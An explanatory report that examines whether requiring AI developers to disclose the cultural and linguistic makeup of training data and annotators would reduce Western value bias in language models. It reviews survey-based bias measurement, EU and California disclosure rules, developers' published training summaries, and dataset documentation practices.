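# Would Mandatory Disclosure of Training Data Makeup Reduce Value Bias in AI?

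## What is value bias, and how could a disclosure reduce it?

Value bias is a systematic tilt in an AI model's answers toward the moral, political or cultural values of some populations, relative to a stated reference. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on enormous quantities of human writing and then on people's judgments of the models' answers. Users ask these models many questions on which people disagree, such as whether divorce is justifiable or whether a strong economy matters more than a good democracy. Most studies find that the answers tend to lean toward the views of people in rich Western countries.

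One proposed remedy is disclosure. California and the European Union already require developers to publish some description of their training data. Some proposals would also require them to disclose the data's cultural and linguistic makeup and the backgrounds of the people who rate model answers. Supporters hope that developers who have to disclose an imbalance will correct it.

### A tilt relative to whom?

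Calling a model biased makes little sense without naming a reference population, the group whose views the model is compared against. A model could reproduce American opinion on religion almost perfectly and still be far from Indonesian opinion. American and Indonesian auditors who each used their own country as the reference would correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether the model is biased.

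*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a measurement of value bias depends on whose answers the models are compared with. The researchers gave two questionnaires on moral values to ten models made in China and ten made in the United States, then compared the answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people. All twenty models answered more like the Americans. On questions about which acts are justifiable, the gap was only about a tenth smaller for the Chinese models. A comparison with American respondents alone would have shown a fairly good fit and no sign of a problem.

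Country is also a crude measure of people's values. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten commercial models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, scoring agreement from 0 to 1. Swedes agreed with the models more than Bulgarians did, by 0.09 on average. But within the pooled sample, richer, better educated and less religious people also agreed more, and Protestants scored about 0.05 above Muslims. Country alone explained roughly as much of the variation between individuals as fifteen social characteristics combined. A developer could disclose a sizeable share of Bulgarian text, but if graduates in Sofia wrote most of it, the average Bulgarian might still disagree with the model.

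Measured bias also depends on the topic of the questions. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with surveys from twelve Asian countries and territories, including Indonesia. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored about 95% of a perfect match on questions that didn't mention religion and about 90% on those that did. An average over all topics would have hidden most of that drop.

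### How researchers measure it

The usual method is to reuse questions that people have already answered. A common source is the World Values Survey, whose latest wave covers 66 countries and regions with more than 1,000 respondents in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). Other questions come from national and cross-national polls, such as those of the Pew Research Center. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic compiled 2,556 such questions for *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, and later studies have reused the collection.

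The researcher asks the model a question with the same answer options that people saw. To get the model's distribution over those options, the researcher either reads off the probability it assigns to each one or asks many times and counts the answers. The human distribution is the share of a country's respondents who chose each option. The researcher then calculates the distance between the two distributions for each question and averages over all the questions to get one score for that model and country.

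One question Durmus and colleagues used is whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The table gives the share choosing the economy, as they report it, and two distances calculated from those shares by assuming, for simplicity, that everyone else chose democracy.

| | Chose "a strong economy" | Earth mover distance from the model | Jensen-Shannon distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
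| Model | 1.35% | 0 | 0 |
| United States | 41.2% | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Turkey | 48.67% | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Russia | 83.08% | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The earth mover distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, as *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) explains. With only two options, this is a subtraction: 0.412 − 0.0135 ≈ 0.40, so about 40 of every 100 answers would have to move. On a longer scale, moving an answer from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" adds more to the distance than moving it to "agree". The Jensen-Shannon distance, which Durmus and colleagues used, compares each distribution with the average of the two. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and it does not depend on the order of the options.

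On this question, the model's answers are closest to those of Americans but still match them poorly, and they are more one-sided than those of any of the three countries. If a developer retrained the model until exactly 41.2% of its answers favoured the economy, its tilt relative to the United States would vanish, but it would still be 0.42 away from Russia. No single set of answers can match every population, so a rule meant to reduce value bias has to specify, or at least imply, which population the model should move closer to.

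### How far to trust the scores

The scores are less reliable than two decimal places suggest. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five leading models of the time on 180 survey questions and changed only the presentation, such as by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is one standard deviation of the differences between countries.

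They also revisited other researchers' claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. The model ranked countries when they forced it to choose, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison and the ranking disappeared.

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found an even starker case in a small model from the French company Mistral. It measured distances between opinions on a scale where the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. When the model reasoned before answering and its answers were sampled many times, it was 0.022 from American opinion, about as close as one Western country is to another. With the same reasoning prompt but only the model's most probable output, the distance was 0.188, much larger than the distance between Germany and Iran. The result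 depended on a technical setting that few readers of a headline would think to ask about.

Models' measured values shift with random sampling and the wording of the prompt, but their Western tilt mostly persists. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested twelve models on ten survey questions. For each model and question, they compared the combined variation from random sampling and rewording with the spread between models. The variation exceeded the spread in 49 of 117 cases. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative could move a model by up to 2.4 units on a widely used map of world cultures, comparable to the distance between countries. Yet all ten models they could place on the map landed in the half associated with self-expression, where Western countries cluster; the other two refused too many questions to be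 placed. Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English, so it is unclear how much of the tilt comes from the models and how much from the test.

Comparisons between models look more reliable than measurements of a model's absolute position. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, gave twenty models short dilemmas with two defensible answers, and varied the role, topic, language and randomness setting. Scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale, but the models kept roughly the same order. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and found that individual answers vary around a stable centre. That centre does not match any country's average, and most of the models were further from their closest country than the two most dissimilar countries are from each other. So "Western" fairly describes the direction of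 the tilt, but the typical model does not resemble an average American.

A harder problem is that survey answers may not reflect the values a model shows in ordinary use. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, ranked the values of eight open models both by questionnaire and by the probability each model assigned to value-laden replies to everyday requests. The rankings from two versions of the questionnaire had a rank correlation of 0.74 with each other, but only about 0.3 with the rankings from everyday replies. This seems to be partly because a questionnaire item makes it obvious which value is being tested.

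The survey method can therefore detect a broad tilt, and can probably rank models under one fixed procedure. But it can't reliably show that a particular model's answers moved slightly closer to Indonesians' answers last year. If a disclosure rule worked, its effects would most likely be small shifts like this, so the method would be a weak test of the rule.

### The stages that shape a model

Developers build a model in stages, and a disclosure could describe any of them.

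Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model reads a very large corpus of web pages, books, code and other text, predicting what comes next at each point. Each error leads to a small adjustment of its internal numbers. Nobody tells the model what to value at this stage, but if most of the text about marriage or policing takes certain things for granted, the model becomes more likely to produce text that shares those assumptions. The "makeup" of training data usually means the languages, regions and sources in this corpus.

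Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, then on judgments about which of several answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common technique, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Some developers also write principles and train the model to follow them. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but that text directly affects how the model answers contested questions and whether it answers them at all.

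Annotators are people developers or their contractors pay to write, label or rate those examples. An annotator in Nairobi and one in Ohio may disagree about which reply to a family quarrel is wiser. Annotators also follow the developer's instructions, so their ratings reflect both their judgment and the developer's. A table of annotators' nationalities would capture only part of what shapes those ratings.

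In 2023, Durmus and colleagues published a brief disclosure close to what reformers now want. Most of their model's pretraining data was in English. The human feedback came mainly from North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. The written principles included some based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and some that encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the United States. The researchers had this information and full access to the model, but wrote that they could not tell beforehand how these influences would combine, so they had to run the survey to find out. They were also surprised to find that the amount of human-feedback training had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled.

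### From a published fact to a changed model

Disclosure rules have a long history outside AI, and a mixed one. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, examined eighteen policies, among them nutrition labels, school report cards and corporate financial reporting, and concluded that the information is often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it is for. Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, argued that such rules work only when the information becomes part of the everyday decisions of both its users and the organisations that disclose it. Publication by itself does nothing to a product. For a rule about training data to reduce value bias, five things have to happen:

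1. The disclosure is accurate, and specific enough to tell one model from another.
2. The facts in it predict the model's values.
3. Someone in a position to act on those facts understands them.
4. That party's action leads the developer to change the model.
5. The change reduces the tilt.

The chain fails if any link fails. An accurate table of languages doesn't help if languages do not predict values, nor does a well-informed public if the developer loses nothing by ignoring it. Even if each step is plausible, it may be unlikely that all of them hold. For example, if each of the five links independently had a 70% chance of holding, the whole chain would hold about 17% of the time. The 70% is invented, and real links are not independent, so this calculation is only an illustration.

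Several parties could interpret a disclosure and put pressure on the model's developer. Users might switch to another chatbot, but they would first have to know which model they are using, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a model can power an application without its users being aware of it. Downstream developers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, are better placed. A Jakarta bank choosing a model for customer service, for example, has staff who can read a technical document, money it can withhold from the model's developer, and a commercial reason to care about Indonesian customers.

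Intermediaries such as journalists, researchers, auditors and rating bodies can turn a dense filing into a score or a story. They rarely buy enough to influence developers themselves, so others must act on what they produce. Regulators can compel a change where the law gives them a standard to enforce, but a duty to publish does not by itself provide one. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) cites earlier critics who found that transparency efforts produce little substantive change without grassroots pressure, and that companies game them easily.

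A disclosure rule could reduce value bias by informing the developer's own staff. If a company has to count its Indonesian text or ask where its annotators live, its engineers may learn something nobody there had checked. They could then fix any problem they find before publication.

These five routes differ in who has to understand the disclosure and what pressure follows. They all also require that the disclosed facts be accurate, that those facts predict the model's values, and that the resulting change work. Four routes could still work if users turn out not to care, but all five fail if the makeup of the data turns out to predict little about a model's values, because even a diligent engineer would be correcting the wrong thing.

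## What must developers disclose now, and what have they published?

The first link in that chain is a disclosure accurate and specific enough to tell one model from another. Two laws now require developers to publish roughly this kind of disclosure. The EU's AI Act has required a summary of training data for new general-purpose models since August 2025, and a California law has required one for generative AI systems since January 2026. Both laws mainly serve copyright holders and people whose personal data is in the training data, and only the European rules address culture, though only slightly.

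### Culture in the EU template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. They must fill in a standard form from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The form is in the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, dated 24 July 2025. The duty applies to free and open-source models as well as commercial ones. It covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning and alignment, so in principle developers must account for their annotators' work as well as web text.

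Paragraph 10 of the notice comes close to making the case for composition disclosure. The Commission writes that knowing the general characteristics of the data can help companies that build on a model assess how diverse the data is. Those companies can then take steps to protect non-discrimination and "language and cultural diversity", both of which appear in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. This is the downstream-developer route. The Commission hopes that a European counterpart of the Jakarta bank will read the summary and act on it.

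Paragraph 22 makes that difficult because it frees developers from disclosing the exact mix of their data. They report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens (word fragments used to measure text), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is ten thousand times the bottom. Suppose one corpus is 95% English and 0.1% Bulgarian, and another is 40% English and 5% Bulgarian. Both developers could truthfully list the same languages and tick the same box, even though Bulgarian's share is fifty times as large in the second corpus.

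The Commission's reason is to protect trade secrets. The Act's preamble calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, and that protects confidential business information. In paragraph 18 the Commission adds that it requires specifics only where people need them to exercise rights under EU law. That test favours copyright holders, who have a definite right they can enforce in court, while a Bulgarian user who finds a chatbot's views on family life foreign has no comparable right.

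The table lists the parts of the form that could reveal something about culture.

| Part of the form | What the developer must provide | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | A description of the languages covered, especially the EU's official ones | The amount of text in each |
| Regional or demographic traits | A description, if the information is "readily available", relevant and practicable | Everything, if it has never collected the information |
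| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones, and a general description of the rest | The makeup of each dataset |
| Licensed data | Whether it has any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | Languages, countries and publishers |
| Crawled websites | A comprehensive description, including geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics, and a list of the top domains | The amount of text from each domain |
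| User data | Which of its services supplied the data | Where the users live |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it | How much there is, and in which languages |
| Human-labelled data | A narrative description | Who the people are and what instructions they followed |

Under the "readily available" condition, a developer must describe the breakdown of its text by country only if it has already counted it. The duty to report therefore gives a company's engineers no reason to check whose text is in the corpus, although prompting such checks was one hope for disclosure.

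The condition doesn't apply to crawled websites, which makes this the strongest cultural question on the form. But the question covers only pages that the developer or a contractor collected itself. If a developer instead takes an Indonesian news site's pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, it reports them under public datasets, where it need not describe their geography. The wording, "geographical, linguistic or demographic", also leaves room for a company to describe only languages.

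The list of domains may be the most useful item for anyone studying culture, although the Commission seems to have designed it for copyright holders. Developers must name the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by amount of content. Small companies must name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A researcher could sort the list by country and language and see, for example, whether the Bulgarian sources were newspapers or machine-translated shopping pages. This analysis would be rough, because developers need not say how much content came from each domain and a .com site can publish from anywhere.

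The last box on the Commission's form covers annotators' work along with scanned books and other offline sources. The Commission's examples include datasets that the developer paid people to label and human-generated data for reinforcement learning. Developers must describe this data in narrative form, but there is no minimum content. Ratings by an AI model go under synthetic data. A developer that downloads a public collection of human ratings can report it as a public dataset and say nothing about the raters. A form that covered pretraining and post-training evenly would give annotators their own page.

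### Fines, deadlines and the first requests

The duty took effect for new models on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and they may leave gaps in their summaries if they explain why they can't reasonably fill them. A developer that keeps training a model must update its summary every six months, or sooner after a major change.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, demand corrections, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office will not check whether particular works are in the training data.

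The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gave the first account of them, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. The Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said it had written to developers that hadn't published the training-data form or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and can then be fined for not answering.

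None of the subjects Virkkunen named concerns the languages or cultures in the data. The Commission is enforcing the summary as a copyright document, and its other priority is safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) opened a late-November round-up with the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Lawyers advise their clients accordingly. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) recommends confirming that the summary and other compliance documents are complete, up to date and consistent with one another. A company could follow that advice fully and still publish a summary with almost no information about culture.

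### California and China

California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) has been in effect since 1 January 2026. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes it as requiring a "high-level summary" across twelve categories, including the types of data, whether the data contains copyrighted or private material, how the developer acquired and cleaned it, and whether any of it is synthetic. None of the categories Orr mentions covers languages, regions or the people who label data. Unlike the AI Act, the California law sets no fine of its own.

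Bias is still an argument for a law like this. Orr describes the common assumption behind such mandates that training data often causes bias and discrimination, so facts about the data should help researchers hold developers to account and help people and companies choose between systems. In California, readers would have to infer a cultural tilt from a description of file types and licences. OpenAI's Californian disclosure lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. Nearly any large developer could have written the same list. Orr points out that such statements don't let readers compare how different datasets might affect particular populations.

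Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged even this modest duty in *xAI v. Bonta*. Orr reports that the company invokes the Fifth Amendment to protect its trade secrets and the First to resist compelled speech. A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the appeal was still under way in late October, according to Orr.

If a court finds that a high-level summary reveals too much, a requirement to publish exact language shares would be even harder to defend. A win for California would not show that such a requirement is lawful, since a court could accept the summaries partly because they are vague. The speech argument might also be stronger against disclosures about culture. The number of Indonesian tokens is a fact, but classifying text by the values it expresses is open to dispute, and a company could object to publishing someone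 else's contested label for its data.

Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason to stay vague. Orr argues that litigation has rewarded developers for being opaque about what is in their datasets. A list of crawled domains would identify potential plaintiffs. Developers also disclose less cultural detail as a result, because it appears in the same document as the list of sources and the same lawyers presumably review both. Developers could publish the cultural detail separately, since a table of languages and their shares would reveal very little about whether a developer had copied a newspaper's archive.

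China's rules address annotators more directly. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require developers to write clear labelling rules, train the annotators who apply them, and explain the rules to the authorities on request. The measures do not require developers to publish who the annotators are or where they come from.

### What developers wrote

The European summaries are the best evidence of what a disclosure duty produces, since every developer answers the same questions. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, a day before the model went on sale in the EU. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, an open model whose developers publish their training data. The two developers have very different attitudes to openness, so one would expect their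 answers about culture to differ too.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Languages | "Multilingual, with strong English coverage", plus substantial representation of EU and other languages | More than 1,000 languages, in 1,782 combinations of language and script |
| Regional and demographic traits | An aim of broad geographic and linguistic coverage | None; notes on licences and filtering instead |
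| Large public text datasets | Common Crawl | Six named datasets, with links |
| Crawled domains | Categories only | None |
| Human-made data | Vendors and "experienced professionals" created examples | Answered "No" |

OpenAI reports "strong English coverage" but gives no number for any language, so the corpus could be 60% English or 95%. In the field for regional and demographic traits, it states what the corpus "aims to provide" rather than what it contains. Its account of crawled pages lists kinds of material, such as reference, scientific and government content, but not where any of it comes from. The Commission wanted the names of websites, but OpenAI describes types of site, including "region-specific portals", without naming a region. OpenAI answered the yes-or-no question of whether it had licensed data from rightsholders by adding and selecting a third option, "Other".

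OpenAI's legally required summary has even less detail about the people involved. It states that OpenAI and its vendors create data to improve the model on many tasks, and gives one example, work with professionals on realistic office tasks. It doesn't mention people who rate answers or their countries. Durmus and colleagues voluntarily disclosed more about such people three years earlier, in a 2023 research paper that stated where most of their annotators came from.

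OpenAI also reports in its summary that it generated synthetic data with three of its earlier models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It used specialised models to produce more data for, among other things, languages in which material is scarce. Some of the training text in a smaller language may therefore be machine-generated rather than written by people who speak it. A table of language shares would count both kinds of text together unless the rule required developers to separate them.

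The Swiss answers are more informative, but they reveal less about culture than the figure of 1,782 suggests. The Swiss National AI Institute writes that the amount of data in each language follows its natural frequency on the web. So the thousand languages are present, but most of them probably in tiny amounts, and the summary gives no shares. The figure counts languages and scripts rather than communities, so it doesn't distinguish between Portuguese from Lisbon and Portuguese from São Paulo. In the field for regional and demographic traits, the institute describes its licence policy and how it respects website opt-outs and removes personal and toxic content. These are admirable practices, but they don't describe the data's regional or demographic makeup.

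The main advantage of the Apertus summary is its list of datasets, which names them, links to them, and points to public code for preparing the data. The institute has not measured the cultural makeup of its corpus, but anyone with enough storage could download the text and, for example, count the Indonesian pages. For GPT-6 Astra, an outsider can identify one large source, Common Crawl, but cannot tell which of its many editions OpenAI used or what was left after filtering.

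The more open developer discloses less about human data. The Swiss institute answers "No" to the catch-all question, and the form requires nothing further. That answer may well be accurate, since the question excludes ready-made public datasets. But the summary also covers the chatbot-style versions of Apertus, and it doesn't identify whose judgments, human or artificial, shaped their answers. The institute also ticks "Yes" for synthetic data and for crawlers but adds no details.

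A developer can say more when it has a reason to. For SpeakLeash, an open collaboration that exists to serve Polish users, local data is a selling point. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that SpeakLeash used an optional comments box in its summary for the model Bielik v3 to describe the regional character of its data. It mentioned legal and administrative texts from Poland and the EU, and Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland.

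Bielik's summary, however, covers only part of the model's training data. SpeakLeash made Bielik by fine-tuning a model from the French company Mistral, and under the European Commission's notice, a developer that modifies someone else's model reports only the data it added. The summary gives a Polish buyer a good account of the data SpeakLeash added, but the buyer depends on Mistral for information about the rest. Mistral has until August 2027 to publish a summary for any model it released before the rules applied.

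At the other end, Microsoft released a document with its Phi-4 model in a format close to the template. Blankvoort and colleagues found that Microsoft answered a question about whether it used public data by stating that it follows all laws on personal information.

The summaries may look alike because the corpora are alike. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that companies are reluctant to admit an open secret, that they all rely on essentially the same public data for core pretraining. If so, even a fully honest list of sources would not help readers tell models apart. The differences would come from how developers filter the text, how heavily they weight each source, and what they do in post-training. Orr makes the related criticism that describing what is in a dataset leaves out how and why it got there. Nobody outside the companies knows how their crawlers choose which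 pages to visit first, and research on web crawlers shows that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. A rule aimed at value bias would do better to cover these decisions than to collect more descriptions of the same public data.

### How researchers graded the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has tracked these documents since the first ones appeared. Blankvoort and colleagues broke the Commission's form into 242 checks, such as whether a developer lists the languages covered and whether its links work. One evaluator scores each check 1, 0.5 or 0, a second verifies the score, and the checks are weighted by importance. The results produce two grades, for transparency and usefulness, each from A+ to F. The transparency grade reflects how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is, while the usefulness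 grade reflects whether people can find, understand and act on it, mainly to enforce their rights.

| | Summaries found | Graded | Models apparently missing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 | 5 | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 38 | 20 |
| December 2026 | 80 | 64 | 46 |

The January figure is on the high side because it includes Microsoft's Phi-4 document, which did not carry the official title. The August figures come from the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the latest come from its *GPAI Training Transparency* page. The growth in missing summaries doesn't necessarily mean that compliance got worse, because developers kept releasing models and the lab announced in August that it would start treating closely related models as separate cases. The totals are also an imperfect measure of success, since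 some of the 80 summaries cover old models, such as Microsoft's Phi-1, whose summaries were not due until 2027.

By a count of the lab's latest list, 27 of the 64 summaries received a D+ or lower for usefulness, and only 11 received a B+ or better. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness. Small and open projects hold most of the top places. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Apertus 1.5 received a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness.

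These grades are a poor measure of cultural disclosure. In the general section of the form, the checks for regional and for demographic traits have a weight of 6 each, out of 220, while a contact address other than the company's general inbox has a weight of 5. For crawled data, geography has a weight of 13, while the list of domains has four checks worth 25 each. In the general, public-dataset and crawled-data sections, every check for languages, regions or demographics counts towards transparency and none counts towards usefulness. A developer could therefore earn an A+ for usefulness without disclosing anything about whose culture is in its data. This scoring is reasonable for the lab's purpose of helping people enforce their rights, but that purpose is different from reducing value bias.

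The AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* gives GPT-6 Astra and Apertus 1.5 similar scores for the general section of the form, which contains the overall language and region fields. GPT-6 Astra gets 66 out of 100 for transparency and 90 for usefulness, and Apertus gets 68 and 93. The two models differ much more on public data sources, where Apertus gets 100 on both measures and GPT-6 Astra gets 46 and 7. Phi-4 gets an F for usefulness overall but scores 100 for usefulness in the general section, where that measure largely concerns whether a reader can identify the company and the model.

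The lab's comments from August are a better guide to specificity than its grades. At that point, it had found no developer that named the websites it crawls, although the form plainly requires a list. Most developers mentioned Common Crawl without giving the edition. Some hedged by saying they "may" filter illegal content, and Google issued single documents for whole families of models that were trained differently. The evaluators also had trouble finding the summaries, as a downstream developer comparing suppliers would have. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

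### Publication came with enforcement

The timing is fairly strong evidence that enforcement made developers publish. The duty had applied since August 2025, but for months the companies whose models most people use published almost nothing. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported the same gap before enforcement began. Open Future suspected that the companies were stalling, each waiting for a rival to publish the first full summary. Within days of the AI Office gaining its enforcement powers, the lab had found 39 summaries, including ones from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral.

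The Commission's first formal requests to companies that had not published the form may have added to the effect, though it has not named the recipients. In early August, the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December there were also summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. Other gaps have lasted. In August the lab pointed out that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for its sibling GPT-5.6 Sol, and Sol was still listed as missing in December. OpenAI might have a defence if one model is built on the other.

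The summaries did not become more specific as their number grew. The four properly labelled summaries from January all had a B+ or better for transparency, while in August the lab put the typical grade at C. Enforcement did not necessarily make anyone vaguer. The early documents came from organisations that wanted to be open, whereas the legal duty mostly added a large number from developers with little wish to write them.

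Those developers show little sign of improving with practice. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra have identical scores in every section of the lab's assessment. Anthropic's eight graded summaries fall within three points of each other on transparency and one point on usefulness. Similar scores don't prove identical wording, but a buyer probably couldn't learn from these summaries how a new model's data differed from the old one's.

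The Commission could change this at least in part without a new law. It has promised to review the template based on experience, and the AI Accountability Lab is already sending it recommendations. It could also insist that developers provide what the current template requires, starting with the list of domains and the geography of crawled pages. Demanding exact language shares would be harder because the Act provides only for a summary. For now, the Jakarta bank would learn from OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra is multilingual, which it could have found out by testing the model. It would learn from the Swiss summary where to download the data, and could then calculate the language shares itself.

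## Can the cultural makeup of training data be measured and checked?

If the Jakarta bank downloaded the Apertus data, it could count the Indonesian pages but not tell who wrote them, where the writers lived or what they believed. Researchers have been designing forms to record such facts since at least 2018, before any AI law required them. The forms are a good guide to what a thorough composition disclosure would contain, and how often people fill them in suggests how much developers record voluntarily.

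### What the documentation forms cover

In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed that every collection of text or speech come with a description of the people behind it. The description would identify the language variety, as a standard code and in prose, so that readers can tell English as spoken in Palo Alto from English in general. It would also give the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status of the speakers or writers, and similar facts about the annotators and whoever wrote their guidelines. This was a lot to ask of the field at the time. Two surveys that Bender and Friedman cite found that between 33% and 81% of conference papers did not name the language they studied, which always seemed to be English.

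In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) propose that every dataset come with a sheet describing its properties, as electronic components do. Their questions apply to any kind of data. They ask creators whether the dataset is a representative sample of something larger, for example in its geographic coverage, and how they checked. They also ask which subpopulations the dataset identifies, in what proportions, and whether the creators observed facts such as a person's language directly or used a model to guess them. They ask about the roles of the people who collected the data, such as students or contractors, and their pay, but not their backgrounds. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the answers because they want creators to reflect on their choices and perhaps change the dataset as a result.

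Dataset nutrition labels, another proposal from 2018, are modeled on the standard panel on food packaging. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, they are meant to help people avoid incomplete or biased training data. A short panel makes datasets easier to compare, but leaves less room for written details, such as whether the text came from Palo Alto or somewhere else.

Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, focus on annotators. They ask developers whether they chose annotators by social characteristics, what aggregated statistics they have about the pool, and whether it includes the communities that a model trained on the data may affect. They also ask for the exact instructions, the platform, the pay, and how individual ratings became the final labels. The last question matters because if three of five annotators find a reply offensive and the developer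 keeps only the majority's label, the other two have no influence on the data but would still appear in a table of annotators' nationalities.

### How often creators fill them in

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a platform where people share datasets and models. Its template for dataset descriptions, called dataset cards, has places for languages, sources and annotators. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found that only 28% of the 6,758 datasets there in July 2022 had a card with any content. In a sample of 321 of those cards, only 18% described who produced the source data and 12% described who annotated it. If the sample was typical, about 3% of datasets on the platform came with a description of their annotators, though some of the others may not have had annotators.

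Popular datasets are much better documented. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analysed 24,065 datasets from March 2023. Only 30.9% had a dataset card with content, but those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had something in all five main sections of the card template, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. However, the top 100 cards were thorough mainly about technical structure, and the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up 2.1% of their text.

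For *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), human annotators checked which individual facts were given in papers about heavily downloaded datasets. In a test set of 88 papers, 72 gave the language and 38 (43%) gave the demographics of the people who annotated the data. This doesn't show an improvement on the earlier 12%, because Arda and colleagues examined papers rather than cards and favoured popular datasets. They also counted generously, accepting "Graduate and undergraduate students", with no country, as the demographic information for MMLU, a well-known set of exam questions.

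Making a field compulsory doesn't guarantee useful content. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, now requires anyone submitting a dataset to attach a machine-readable file with responsible-AI information, in a format that has a field for annotator demographics. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports discouraging results for a similar kind of file, based on standard records generated for 97,940 Hugging Face models. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211, or 0.22%, had one that went beyond placeholder text. Only 39% named any dataset. The software that generated the records probably missed some information, since it found no account of training for any of the models.

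Documentation seems thinnest where annotators are involved. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) reports that datasets with crowdsourced annotation tended to have less complete dataset cards (a correlation of −0.384). *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), an audit of 16 evaluation resources, found that their creators documented annotators and assumptions about locale less consistently than other matters.

Good documentation can also hide a weak part of a dataset. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) calls the description of XTREMESPEECH, a collection covering four countries and four languages, otherwise exemplary. But the description covers the collection as a whole. In the Kenyan part, agreement on the labels was only 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A developer who trusted the general description would have overestimated how reliable the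 Kenyan labels were.

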